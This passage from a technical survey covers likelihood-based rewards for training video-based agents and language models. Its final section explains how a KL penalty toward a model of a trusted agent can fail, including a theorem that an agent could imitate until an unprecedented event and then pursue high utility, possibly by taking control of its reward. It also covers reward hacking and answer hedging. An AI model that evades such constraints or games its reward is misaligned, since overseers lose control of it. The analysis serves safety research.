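The model had seen the arm and the task in training, but not together. It was given a label for the task but not for the arm, which it had to recognise from the preceding frames. It could learn what the label meant from the Sawyer's videos, how a Franka looks and moves from the Franka's other 30 tasks, and how one label applies to both arms from the 20 shared tasks.

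Escontrela and colleagues also checked the model directly. From one starting frame, it generated plausible videos of the Franka doing the new task (their example involves a saucepan). It also gave expert recordings higher likelihoods than random movements. The trained agent is stronger evidence, because expert movements are easy to tell from random ones, but it is only one case. Of the 66 combinations of two arms and 33 tasks, 13 were missing from the training data.

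The labels also limit this approach on new tasks, because the model learns a separate set of internal adjustments for each label and has none for a task without a label.

### Tasks missing from the training videos

Huang and colleagues trained Diffusion Reward's video model, without task labels, on a mix of videos from seven Meta-World tasks. They then froze the model and used it to train agents on five other Meta-World tasks with different objects. Diffusion Reward did much better than the competing methods on all five. VIPER's reward transferred less well on most of them, especially when the agent had to open something. Diffusion Reward also beat VIPER in most cases on three further tasks.

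These agents also received the sparse task reward, so the experiment shows that a learned reward can help an agent discover how to succeed at a new task, but not that it can specify the task. A model without labels has no information about whether an unfamiliar drawer should end up open or shut. It can carry over more general patterns, such as how a competent arm moves steadily towards an object.

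Another test by Huang and colleagues supports this reading. They trained the classifier from Adversarial Motion Priors on closing a door, froze it, and used it as a reward for opening a drawer. It worked fairly well, possibly because it had learned to recognise reaching for objects, but Diffusion Reward did better.

The learned reward also separates good behaviour from bad less clearly on new tasks. Huang and colleagues scored runs of varying quality on 15 tasks outside the training set. Expert-like runs still tended to score higher, but by a smaller margin than on the training tasks.

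Likelihood scores can drop even when the task is familiar. Across the seven training tasks, VIPER's reward was markedly lower for expert videos left out of its training set than for those in it, although both showed optimal behaviour. This suggests that the model had partly memorised its training videos. An agent learning from this reward always produces new videos, so it gets the lower scores however well it performs.

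A drop in score that affected all new behaviour equally would do no harm, because the agent learns by comparing runs. But suppose a recording from the training set scores −100 nats, a new expert run −160 and a clumsy run −170. Of the 70 nats between the recording and the clumsy run, 60 come from the model's familiarity with the recording and only 10 from skill.

Entropy-based rewards were almost the same for the unseen expert videos as for the familiar ones, especially with the diffusion model. This may be because entropy doesn't depend on whether the prediction was right. Suppose a model gives one code a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.17 nats, so the entropy reward is −0.17 whichever code comes next. If one of the three less probable codes occurs, the likelihood reward is −4.61.

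This leniency may help when behaviour is unfamiliar but competent, but it could also reward mistakes. On Adroit's robot-hand tasks, the diffusion model gave flawed behaviour higher rewards than VideoGPT did, which Huang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the more complex actions and more varied scenes. In two Meta-World tasks, the diffusion model also sometimes mispredicted the coloured dot that marks the agent's target, an error that matters for transfer.

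The reward carried over to a new button position on a real robot. Huang and colleagues trained reward models on 50 expert videos of a Franka arm pressing a button, used them to score stored data, and trained policies on the scored data. The policy trained with Diffusion Reward could press the button in a position it had not seen, and it succeeded much more often than the policy trained with VIPER.

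### Why more context can make transfer worse

On Adroit's door and hammer tasks, Huang and colleagues found that a video model given one or two past frames produced a good reward, while four or eight made performance slightly worse. Extra frames give the model more information, but they can also let it fit particular recordings too closely, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the expert's trajectories.

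The Adroit data makes this plausible. It has 50 videos per task and 3,346 frames in total, or about 22 frames per video, so eight frames cover more than a third of a typical video. Suppose two frames of a hand approaching a door handle resemble moments in ten videos. The model then has to learn what usually follows in all ten. If eight frames match only one video, the model can predict well in training by memorising how that video continues. Memorising doesn't help with a new approach to the handle, which matches none of the videos closely.

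Longer contexts improved VIPER's performance on Control Suite tasks, but those tasks were in the model's training set. Many of them also involve repetitive movement, so one recording can contain many examples of the same stride. More varied recordings should make a long context less likely to cause overfitting. The evidence for overfitting is weak, though, because the decline was small and came from two tasks with three training runs each.

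### A new colour or a new body

A video model trained on an orange cheetah may give a grey one low likelihoods however well it runs. XIPER, which Yang and colleagues introduced in June 2026, redraws the agent's frames to look like the expert's before scoring them. If T is the network that redraws a frame, the reward before the exploration bonus is

```
r_t = log p( T(x_{t+1}) | T(recent frames) )
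```

where p comes from a VideoGPT model trained only on expert videos.

T has to learn without matching pairs of frames, because nobody has pictures of the agent and the expert in exactly the same pose. Yang and colleagues instead recorded both bodies taking random actions, with 50 runs per task for each. T trains against a second network f, called the critic:

```
T minimises and f maximises:
E_agent[ f(T(x)) ]  -  E_expert[ f(x') ]  +  λ × E_agent[ cost(x, T(x)) ]
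```

The critic learns to give high values to redrawn frames and low values to genuine frames of the expert's body. T learns to lower the values the critic gives its frames, which makes them look genuine. The last term penalises T for changing the picture more than necessary. Without it, T could redraw a fallen cheetah as a running one, and the agent would get a high reward for falling over.

This contest between two networks resembles adversarial imitation, but it ends before the agent starts practising. T and the video model then stay frozen.

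T learns from random movements but later has to redraw skilled ones. Yang and colleagues tested how well it does this using FID, a measure of how much two sets of images differ. On Cheetah-run, redrawn frames of a skilled grey cheetah were fairly close to real frames of the orange expert. But FID compares whole sets, so it doesn't measure whether each frame kept the right pose, and the score would be the same if T swapped the poses of two frames.

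Yang and colleagues then trained agents without any task reward on two groups of Control Suite tasks. In eight tasks, the agent was grey and the expert orange. In the other three, the agent had a thicker body, which changed its dynamics as well as its appearance. XIPER beat the competing methods on most tasks (9 of 12 according to a caption, though the text lists only 11).

Ordinary VIPER, which scores the agent's frames without redrawing them, did reasonably well when only the colour changed. A grey cheetah has the same outline and movement as an orange one, so much of what the video model had learned still applied. VIPER's performance collapsed when the body changed.

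XIPER depends heavily on how well T redraws the agent. Yang and colleagues trained versions of T of different quality and tested them on three of the colour tasks. The worst version led to poor performance on all three. A mid-quality version matched or beat the best one on the more forgiving movement tasks, but failed completely on Cartpole Balance, where the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart.

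Balancing requires much more precision than running. If the pole is 20 pixels long in the image, tilting it by 3 degrees moves its tip by only about one pixel. An error of that size in T's output could make a tipping pole look upright, whereas a cheetah with a leg one pixel out of place is still recognisably running.

In recordings of a real robot arm, T removed cables and other hardware that were absent from the simulated expert videos. But no agent was trained on the resulting rewards, and an agent that was might learn to seek out positions that T redraws wrongly.

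Transfer from people to robots would be harder still. T needs recordings of the expert's body moving at random, which are easy to make in a simulator, but few videos show people moving this way. T also works on one frame at a time, so it can change how the agent looks but not how fast it moves. If a heavier robot takes twice as long to lift its arm, the redrawn video will be just as slow, and the model of the expert may give it a low likelihood. Yang and colleagues add that random actions may not cover the situations that arise in long, precise tasks.

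### Have larger video models improved transfer?

Escontrela and colleagues concluded in 2023 that better generalisation would require larger pretrained video models. They suggested fine-tuning such a model on a few demonstrations or using text to specify the task. A step like this is necessary because a general video model should also assign high likelihood to ordinary clumsy behaviour, so a high likelihood would not indicate skill.

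Large video models have since improved transfer when used to choose actions rather than to provide a reward. According to *WAM-RL* (2026), DreamZero, a policy that predicts future video and actions together, generalises to new situations and bodies substantially better than conventional models that map images and instructions to actions.

GenReward uses a large video model (about 5 billion parameters) for rewards, but not the model's likelihoods. Wang and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning for a simulated walker, and the agent did as well with a generated goal video as with a real one. The model's visual knowledge therefore seems to carry over, although the agent also received the task reward.

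Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, do use a log-probability from a large pretrained model, but it is the probability of an answer and not of a frame. They show a vision-language model the video so far, state that it completes a given task, and ask whether this is true. The reward is

```
r_t = log p( "True" | video so far, instruction )
```

This needs no expert videos or further training. Over 150 successful recordings, the average reward was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, so the reward depends on the task, not just on how long the robot has been moving.

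The table compares versions of TOPReward with Robometer, which was trained to estimate progress. The first two columns show how consistently the scores rise over time in successful recordings, where 1 is perfect. The last column gives the probability that a success scores higher than a failure.

| Reward model | Time order, Open X-Embodiment | Time order, ManiRewardBench | Success against failure |
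|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.874 | 0.942 | 0.939 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.890 | 0.864 | 0.965 |
| TOPReward, Molmo2-8B | 0.525 | 0.619 | not reported |
| Robometer, 4B | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.930 |

A model with four times as many parameters did better on two of the three measures and worse on the third. The choice of model mattered more than the number of parameters, since two models with 8 billion parameters gave very different results. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) considers vision-language models better at generalising than likelihood or entropy rewards, but warns that they can hallucinate and mislead the agent.

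Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the probability of the whole instruction given the video. This has a close connection to video likelihoods, because Bayes' rule gives

```
log p(video | instruction) - log p(video)
    =  log p(instruction | video) - log p(instruction)
```

The left-hand side measures how much more probable the video becomes when the model is given the instruction. The last term is the same for every video, so both sides rank videos by the probability of the instruction. This version worked less well than asking for "True". Chen and colleagues suspect that objects in view make their own names more probable. If the task is to peel an apple, the word "apple" is likely as soon as an apple appears, whether or not the robot peels it. A video model that takes text could similarly give high likelihoods to any video that contains the right objects.

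On a real robot arm, Chen and colleagues used TOPReward to give more weight to the useful parts of demonstrations when cloning them. Over six tasks with ten trials each, the total score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60. The experiment didn't train an agent to maximise the reward, so it doesn't show whether an agent could exploit it. None of these studies trains an agent on the likelihood of its frames under a large pretrained video model, which would test Escontrela and colleagues' prediction directly.

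## How are likelihood rewards used to train language models?

Researchers already train language models with likelihood rewards from large pretrained models, but these rewards score answers instead of whole demonstrations. The model receives a question x and writes out its reasoning z. The training program then appends a prewritten reference answer y*. The reward for z is the probability, or log-probability, that the model assigns to y* given x and z.

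The usual alternative is to let the model write its own answer and have a program award 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare numbers or run tests. Checking answers is harder in law or medicine, where a correct answer can take many forms. A second language model can act as the judge, but *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the judge takes up memory during training and that the model being trained may learn to exploit it. A likelihood reward needs only the reference answer. As with video frames, scoring that answer also takes much less compute than generating a new one.

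Unlike in VIPER, the expert data contain only answers, so the reward doesn't require the model's reasoning to resemble anyone else's. The scorer is also usually the model being trained, rather than a separate model as in VIPER. The reward can therefore rise because the model writes better reasoning, or because it gets better at predicting reference answers from the reasoning it already writes.

The reference answer ties the reward to something outside the model. Rewards that depend only on a model's own confidence tend to lead to reward hacking or a loss of variety, according to earlier work cited in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026).

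### Why a probability can replace a checker

Zhou and colleagues call their method VeriFree. It rests on a short calculation. Suppose that only one string, y*, counts as correct. For any given reasoning z, the average reward from a checker is

```
sum over answers y of  p(y | x, z) × (1 if y = y*, otherwise 0)
    =  p(y* | x, z)
```

because every term except one is zero. Averaging over the reasoning as well shows that a model trained on this probability has the same objective as a model trained with the checker.

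The probability is also a less noisy reward. If the reasoning gives the model a 30 percent chance of writing the correct answer, the checker awards 1 about three times in ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree awards 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's estimate of the training gradient never has a higher variance than the checker's. In its basic form, that estimate is

```
p(y* | x, z) × [ gradient of log p(z | x)  +  gradient of log p(y* | x, z) ]
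```

The first term makes reasoning that leads to the reference answer more frequent. The second is ordinary supervised training on the answer, but with less weight when the reasoning supports it poorly.

With a log-probability reward, the second term always has a weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this could encourage bad reasoning, though they did not measure the effect. For example, if the model's reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples but the reference answer is 6, training still pushes it to write 6 after that reasoning.

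The VeriFree experiments used three Qwen3 base models, trained on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two multiple-choice benchmarks after training with VeriFree and after training on the judgements of a separate verifier model.

| Benchmark and model size | Before training | Verifier model | VeriFree |
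|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 1.7 billion parameters | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| SuperGPQA, 1.7 billion | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| SuperGPQA, 4 billion | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| SuperGPQA, 8 billion | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

The two methods are almost equally accurate, so VeriFree's main advantage is that it doesn't need the second model. Reasoning skills learned through VeriFree also carried over between subjects, since a model trained without any mathematics questions still improved at mathematics.

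### Probability or log-probability?

The limit of seven tokens matters because the probability of a long answer is tiny. Suppose a reference answer has 200 tokens, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.80 after one piece of reasoning and 0.85 after a better piece.

| Scoring rule | 0.80 per token | 0.85 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
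| Mean token probability | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Log-probability | −44.6 | −32.5 |

If the rewards are raw probabilities, both are practically zero, so the model learns almost nothing from the difference. Multiplying all the rewards by a large constant would not fix this, because the better reasoning would still score about 185,000 times as high as the other. With ratios that large, the best of several attempts would usually make the differences between the rest negligible. The log-probabilities differ by 12.1 nats, which the model can learn from.

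The mean token probability also gives a usable signal. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it because a single unexpected token affects it less than it affects the product of the probabilities. The paper compares three-token answers with probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The second product is five times the first, and its logarithm is 1.6 nats higher, but the mean rises only from 0.537 to 0.550. A harmless synonym in the reference answer therefore has little effect on the mean, but so does a crucial word. In a 200-token answer, the probability of the word "not" can change the mean by at most 0.005.

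RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The subtracted score is the same for every attempt at a question, so it would cancel in any algorithm that compares attempts with their average. In such an algorithm, any effect must come from the cut-off at zero, which gives all unhelpful reasoning the same reward. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a benchmark of science and mathematics problems.

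Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 77,000 questions outside mathematics, and its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 53.6. Training with rewards from a rule-based checker gave 52.6, and their own run of VeriFree gave 49.4. General-Reasoner, which uses a trained verifier model, scored 52.0.

Replacing the mean token probability with the likelihood of the whole answer reduced accuracy on TheoremQA from 55.4 to 33.5 percent. The model had scored 41.4 percent before training, so training with this rule made it worse. RLPR's training data had no seven-token limit, which probably explains why the rule did so much worse here than in VeriFree's own experiments.

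### A comparison on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested these scoring rules under the same conditions, using two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Two of their datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short answers that a program can check.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two training runs. "Greedy" means the model always writes its most probable next token, and "sampled" means it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

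| Model, dataset and decoding | Checker (0/1) | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH, greedy | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama, MATH, sampled | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH, greedy | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen, MATH, sampled | 55.4 | 53.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR, greedy | 28.6 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.4 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR, sampled | 28.5 | 28.5 | 21.7 | 18.0 |
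| Qwen, DeepScaleR, greedy | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR, sampled | 38.6 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 25.8 |

With greedy decoding, the choice of reward makes little difference. The likelihood rewards usually scored slightly higher than the checker, although the log-probability reward scored slightly lower for Qwen on DeepScaleR. All the rewards, including the checker, did far better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the reference answer without reasoning first and scored only 10 to 18 percent.

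With sampling, models trained on log-probability were 7 to 13 points less accurate than models trained with the checker. To see why, suppose the reasoning leaves two possible answers, A, which is right 60 percent of the time, and B, which is right 40 percent of the time. The expected probability reward is highest if the model always writes A, while the expected log-probability is highest if the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A in both cases and is right 60 percent of the time, but sampling from the model trained on log-probability is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

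That second model has more accurate probabilities, as measured by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. Qwen's perplexity on MATH was 8.25 after training with the checker, 5.85 with the probability reward, 1.55 with the log-probability reward and 1.99 with supervised fine-tuning. On DeepScaleR, training with the checker raised Qwen's perplexity from 13 to 35, because the model became confident even when it was wrong. A user who only wants one answer can decode greedily and ignore this, but it matters to anyone who uses the model's probabilities to decide when to trust it.

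### Long answers and vanishing reasoning

The other two datasets, Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs), each have about 50,000 training examples. Their answers are long, and no simple program can check them. The table gives the perplexity of the reference answers.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability | Supervised fine-tuning |
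|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

As the 200-token example suggests, the models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward. The log-probability reward worked, but only as well as supervised fine-tuning. Llama's reasoning on NuminaProof shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. The model had stopped reasoning, so its training was essentially supervised fine-tuning, which explains why the two methods performed equally well.

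Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of this collapse to a pattern in the untrained models. Across many attempts at the same question, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, so training initially favoured short reasoning. Reasoning also shortened at first on the short-answer problems, but it later grew back. Qwen's reasoning on MATH went from 222 tokens before training to 381 by the end.

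They tried to prevent the collapse by penalising short reasoning and by holding the model closer to its starting point with a KL penalty. Both kept the reasoning longer but made the reference answers less probable. Before reinforcement learning, they also tried training the model to predict answers after its own reasoning. Reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results were still no better than those from supervised fine-tuning.

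They have no complete explanation. One possibility is that the model can do the necessary computation while writing a long answer. Another is that useful long reasoning takes longer to learn. To support the second, they cite Tang and colleagues' work on JEPO, a more elaborate log-probability reward that beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers after about ten times as much training.

The tests on long answers also provide little evidence about quality, because they measured how well the models predicted the reference proofs, not whether the models' own proofs were valid. A model can predict the wording of a reference proof well and still make a fatal mistake when it writes its own.

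### Credit for individual tokens

All these rewards give one score to a whole piece of reasoning, even if only one step in it was useful. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, keep the log-probability of the reference answer as the main reward but divide the credit unevenly between tokens. For each token of the reasoning, they compute

```
log p(token | question, y*, earlier tokens)
    -  log p_start(token | question, earlier tokens)
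```

where p_start is a frozen copy of the model from before training. A token gets extra credit if it becomes more probable once the model has seen the answer. The method standardises these differences within each response, clips extreme values, and limits their size so that they can never turn a reward into a penalty.

Piao and Park trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 21,000 questions with three different rewards and tested it on 11 benchmarks.

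| Average accuracy (%) | Before training | Checker (0/1) | Log-probability | GeneralThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science (7 benchmarks) | 28.8 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 |
| General (4 benchmarks) | 31.2 | 34.6 | 36.4 | 37.0 |

Comparing the checker with the plain log-probability supports the earlier findings, since the two tie on mathematics and science and the log-probability does better on general questions.

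The evidence for crediting individual tokens is weaker. More than half of GeneralThinker's lead in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 20 to 30 percent, a difference of four questions out of 40. The method is also sensitive to the weight of the token credit. At the three other weights Piao and Park tried, its general average was between 34.0 and 35.0, below the 36.4 reached with the plain log-probability. Without clipping and the limit on size, the average was 34.3.

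### Rewards during pretraining

Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, teaches it to predict the next token of ordinary text. That text can supply the reference answers, so a likelihood reward needs no set of questions. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have the model write a short chain of thought before it predicts a token, then reward the thought for how much it helps:

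```
r = log p(next token | text so far, thought)
    -  log p_average(next token | text so far)
```

Here p_average is a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, which predicts the next token without using a thought. If the thought raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or 0.92.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses a simpler reward based on whether the model predicts the next token correctly. RLP also rewards improvements that fall short of a correct prediction. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with each method, using the same amount of computation. RLP averaged 42.9 percent on mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 35.7 percent for the simpler reward.

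A model trained with RLP on 170 million tokens averaged 43.4 percent, compared with 38.0 percent for a model that used the same computation for ordinary pretraining on 6 billion tokens. Some of RLP's advantage remained after fine-tuning. In the main experiment with the same model, the average after identical fine-tuning was 42.5 percent with RLP and 39.9 percent with ordinary pretraining on the same text.

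The results for a larger model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, are more mixed. RLP raised its average from 42.8 to 61.3 percent, but after further training its lead over the model without RLP narrowed to 2.8 points (68.1 against 65.3). In science, the RLP model scored higher when it gave one greedy answer (64.5 against 58.9) but lower when scores were averaged over four runs (64.8 against 66.9).

Hatamizadeh and colleagues say they let p_average lag behind the model partly to limit reward hacking. But the lag can't have this effect in their published algorithm. The model writes several thoughts at each position, and the algorithm compares each thought's reward with the mean reward. The p_average term is the same for every thought, so it cancels. The fixed text is a more convincing safeguard, because the model can't change the next token to make it easier to predict.

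### Learning from expert answers with a critic

A likelihood reward works poorly when good answers have little in common, as with poems. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) instead introduces RARO, which trains the model adversarially, as GAIL does for physical tasks. A critic learns to compare the model's answers with an expert's while the model learns to do well in that comparison. The reward is therefore for answers the model wrote itself, and the model doesn't have to make the expert's exact words probable.

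On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, RARO nearly matched training with a checker and did better than the other methods that don't use one. It also beat every baseline at writing poetry. Stability is a concern, as with other adversarial methods. The paper lists three goals for future work: more stable training across different subjects, better sample efficiency, and a reward that is easier to interpret.

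### Different wording, primed answers and wrong references

Likelihood rewards give too little credit to a correct answer worded differently from the reference answer. If the reference is "8/5" and correct reasoning leaves the model equally likely to write "8/5" or "1.6", the probability reward is 0.5 when it should be 1. Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding equivalent correct answers to a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy improved only slightly, so one reference was nearly enough. But mathematical answers have few common forms, so the loss could be greater for a paragraph of legal advice.

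Checkers also have trouble with differences in wording. Yu and colleagues had people label several responses to each of 100 questions, then measured how often a correct response scored higher than an incorrect one. On general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, and a trained verifier model scored 0.69. The mean token probability scored higher than the verifier model on both general and mathematical questions, even when computed by a model with 0.5 billion parameters. These tests used responses from a model that had not been trained on this reward, so they don't show whether the reward stays accurate once a model optimises it.

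Reasoning can also make the reference answer probable without justifying it. The model doesn't see the answer while reasoning, so it can't copy it, but it can mention several candidates. Suppose it can't decide between 6 and 7. If it picks one at random and gives it a probability of 0.999, leaving 0.001 for the other, its average log-probability is about −3.5. If it writes that the answer is either 6 or 7 and gives each a probability of 0.5, its log-probability is −0.69. The log-probability reward is therefore higher on average when the model hedges, whereas the probability reward averages 0.5 either way. None of these studies measured how often trained models hedge like this.

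Leaks can occur more directly in GeneralThinker, because it computes token credit given the answer. A token that merely repeats the answer or its format can become much more probable and earn extra credit. Piao and Park acknowledge that such cues may affect the signal, but did not measure how often this happens.

Finally, the reference answer may be wrong. Any reward based on it, including a checker's, then favours reasoning that leads to the same mistake. Log-probability rewards are probably the most vulnerable. If a wrong reference has a probability of 0.0001 after one attempt and 0.001 after another, the probability rewards differ by only 0.0009, which hardly affects training. The log-probabilities differ by 2.3 nats, as much as between 0.1 and 1, so training pushes the model firmly towards the attempt that made the wrong answer more likely. This sensitivity to small probabilities is also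 what makes log-probability usable for long answers. Zhou and colleagues used a larger language model to filter out low-quality data, but none of these experiments measured how much damage wrong references do.

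## Does staying likely under a model of a trusted agent keep a strong agent safe?

A strong agent can do less harm if it stays close to a trusted agent, but a designer can usually keep it close only to a learned model of the trusted agent. That model assigns some probability to actions the trusted agent would never take. An agent that only imitates the model will rarely take them, but one that also maximises another reward may seek them out.

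### The likelihood reward inside a KL penalty

Developers often fine-tune a language model by rewarding each response y with a score r(y), which comes from a model of human preferences. They also penalise the KL divergence between the policy and the base model, the predictive model from which training starts. Written out, this objective contains a likelihood reward:

```
E[ r(y) ]  -  β × KL(policy || base)
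    =  E[ r(y) ]  +  β × E[ log base(y) ]  +  β × H(policy)
```

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The middle term pays the agent for responses that are probable under the base model, just as VIPER pays for probable frames. The last term is the entropy that a pure likelihood reward leaves out. The policy that maximises the whole objective is

```
policy(y) = base(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z
```

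where Z is a normalising constant. Suppose the base model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, and the reward is 10 for the rare response and 0 for the others.

| Objective | Common response | Second response | Rare response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Likelihood and entropy | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| Likelihood, entropy and reward, β = 2 | 52.3% | 34.8% | 12.9% |
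| Likelihood, entropy and reward, β = 1 | 2.6% | 1.7% | 95.7% |

The second row matches the base model. The last two rows show the result of optimising another reward while staying close to it. Halving β is enough to make a rare response the usual one.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the solution as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The trained policy approximates this posterior. They prove this by showing that the objective equals β log Z − β KL(policy || solution), so maximising it means matching the solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats this proof and applies the result to black-box agents.

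Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that training with a KL penalty works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. Training on reward alone makes a language model repetitive and less fluent, while a method that matches a target distribution without reinforcement learning gets results comparable to those from the penalised objective. They concede that their account doesn't yet explain why the reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

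The Bayesian reading explains what the penalty does, but it doesn't make the result safe. Setting β small amounts to treating the reward as very strong evidence, even if the reward is wrong. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also reports that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, the penalty yields more measured reward but no more true reward.

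### What a KL budget allows

A designer can also set a fixed limit, or budget, on the divergence. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the base model's episodes have some property, and the agent behaves exactly like the base model except that its episodes always have it. Each of those episodes becomes 1,000 times as probable, so the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

The 6.9 nats are the total for the whole episode, however long it is. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) states the general rule that the divergence between two policies' trajectories equals the expected sum of their divergences at each step. Over 10,000 tokens, 6.9 nats averages 0.0007 nats per token. Nearly all of the divergence could also come from the opening sentence, if the agent then follows the base model's predictions of how such an episode continues. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the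 average divergence per token is tiny.

Larger budgets permit much rarer events. With 10 nats, an agent can take an event that has a probability of two in a billion under the base model and make it happen about half the time. Only events with a probability of exactly zero under the base model are ruled out at every finite budget.

If the reference is the trusted agent itself, staying close to it still gives useful protection. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) relies on an earlier theorem in which the KL divergence between two policies limits the difference in their expected costs. But the paper points out that a designer who has only recordings of the expert cannot compute KL(agent || expert). The recordings can be used to compute only the reverse, KL(expert || agent).

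### Close to the model, far from the person

The same limitation affects the base model. Training makes KL(trusted || base) small, but that divergence averages over what the trusted agent does, so it hardly penalises the base model for putting a little probability on other acts. Suppose a base model puts 0.001 of its probability on acts the trusted agent would never perform and otherwise matches the trusted agent perfectly. Its divergence is only 0.001 nats. An agent that performs only those acts has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the base model and an infinite divergence from the trusted agent.

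Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that better prediction won't remove this gap. In an unprecedented situation, a careful predictor lacks the evidence to rule out everything the trusted agent would refuse to do. Simple behaviour should be especially hard to rule out, because simple explanations deserve more weight. They prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that no computer can run exactly. It includes every computable way of predicting a sequence, gives an n-bit program a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

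In their setting, trusted people choose the first actions in one long sequence of actions and observations, and the base model learns from these. The agent then takes over. It maximises a utility between 0 and 1, predicts its environment with the same kind of mixture of programs, and has a KL budget for its whole lifetime. At some point an event E occurs for the first time. The theorem says that for any utility v below the best achievable, some policy is expected to exceed v from then on at a cost of less than Δ bits, where

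```
Δ = K(utility function) + K(E) + K(v × base model's probability of the history) + d
```

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and d is the length of some general code for planning. (The printed theorem divides the sum by log 2, which gives a looser bound than the proof.)

The proof modifies the programs that predict the trusted agent. For example, a program that predicts a cautious driver is changed to predict caution only until the first snowfall, and then to predict the actions chosen by a search for high utility. The new program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Both programs make identical predictions before it snows, so data from that period cannot change the ratio of their weights. Applying this change to every program shows that, once it snows, the base model gives the high-utility policy at least 2^−Δ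 of its probability. An agent that follows this policy therefore incurs a total penalty of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, for departing from the base model over the rest of its life.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data leaves fewer simple events unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the arrival of time step 10¹² is unprecedented and takes very few symbols to describe. The agent can imitate the base model until such an event and save its budget for afterwards.

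The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. Its conclusion is alarming only if we also assume that near-maximal utility is bad for people. Cohen and colleagues cite arguments for this assumption, including that an agent could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of how people assign it.

The size of Δ matters too. A budget of 20 nats is only about 29 bits, and a program that plans would ordinarily need many more, so the theorem doesn't show that so small a budget fails. The theorem is more worrying for designers who limit the divergence per step. A limit of 0.001 nats per step adds up to 1,000 nats, or about 1,440 bits, over a million steps, while the divergence needed to switch to the high-utility policy stays the same.

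Replacing KL with another measure of distance, such as total variation, may make things worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how improbable the actions that gained it were. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximise the agent's utility become more probable, even if the base model is a perfect copy of the trusted agent.

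### A teacher who says nothing

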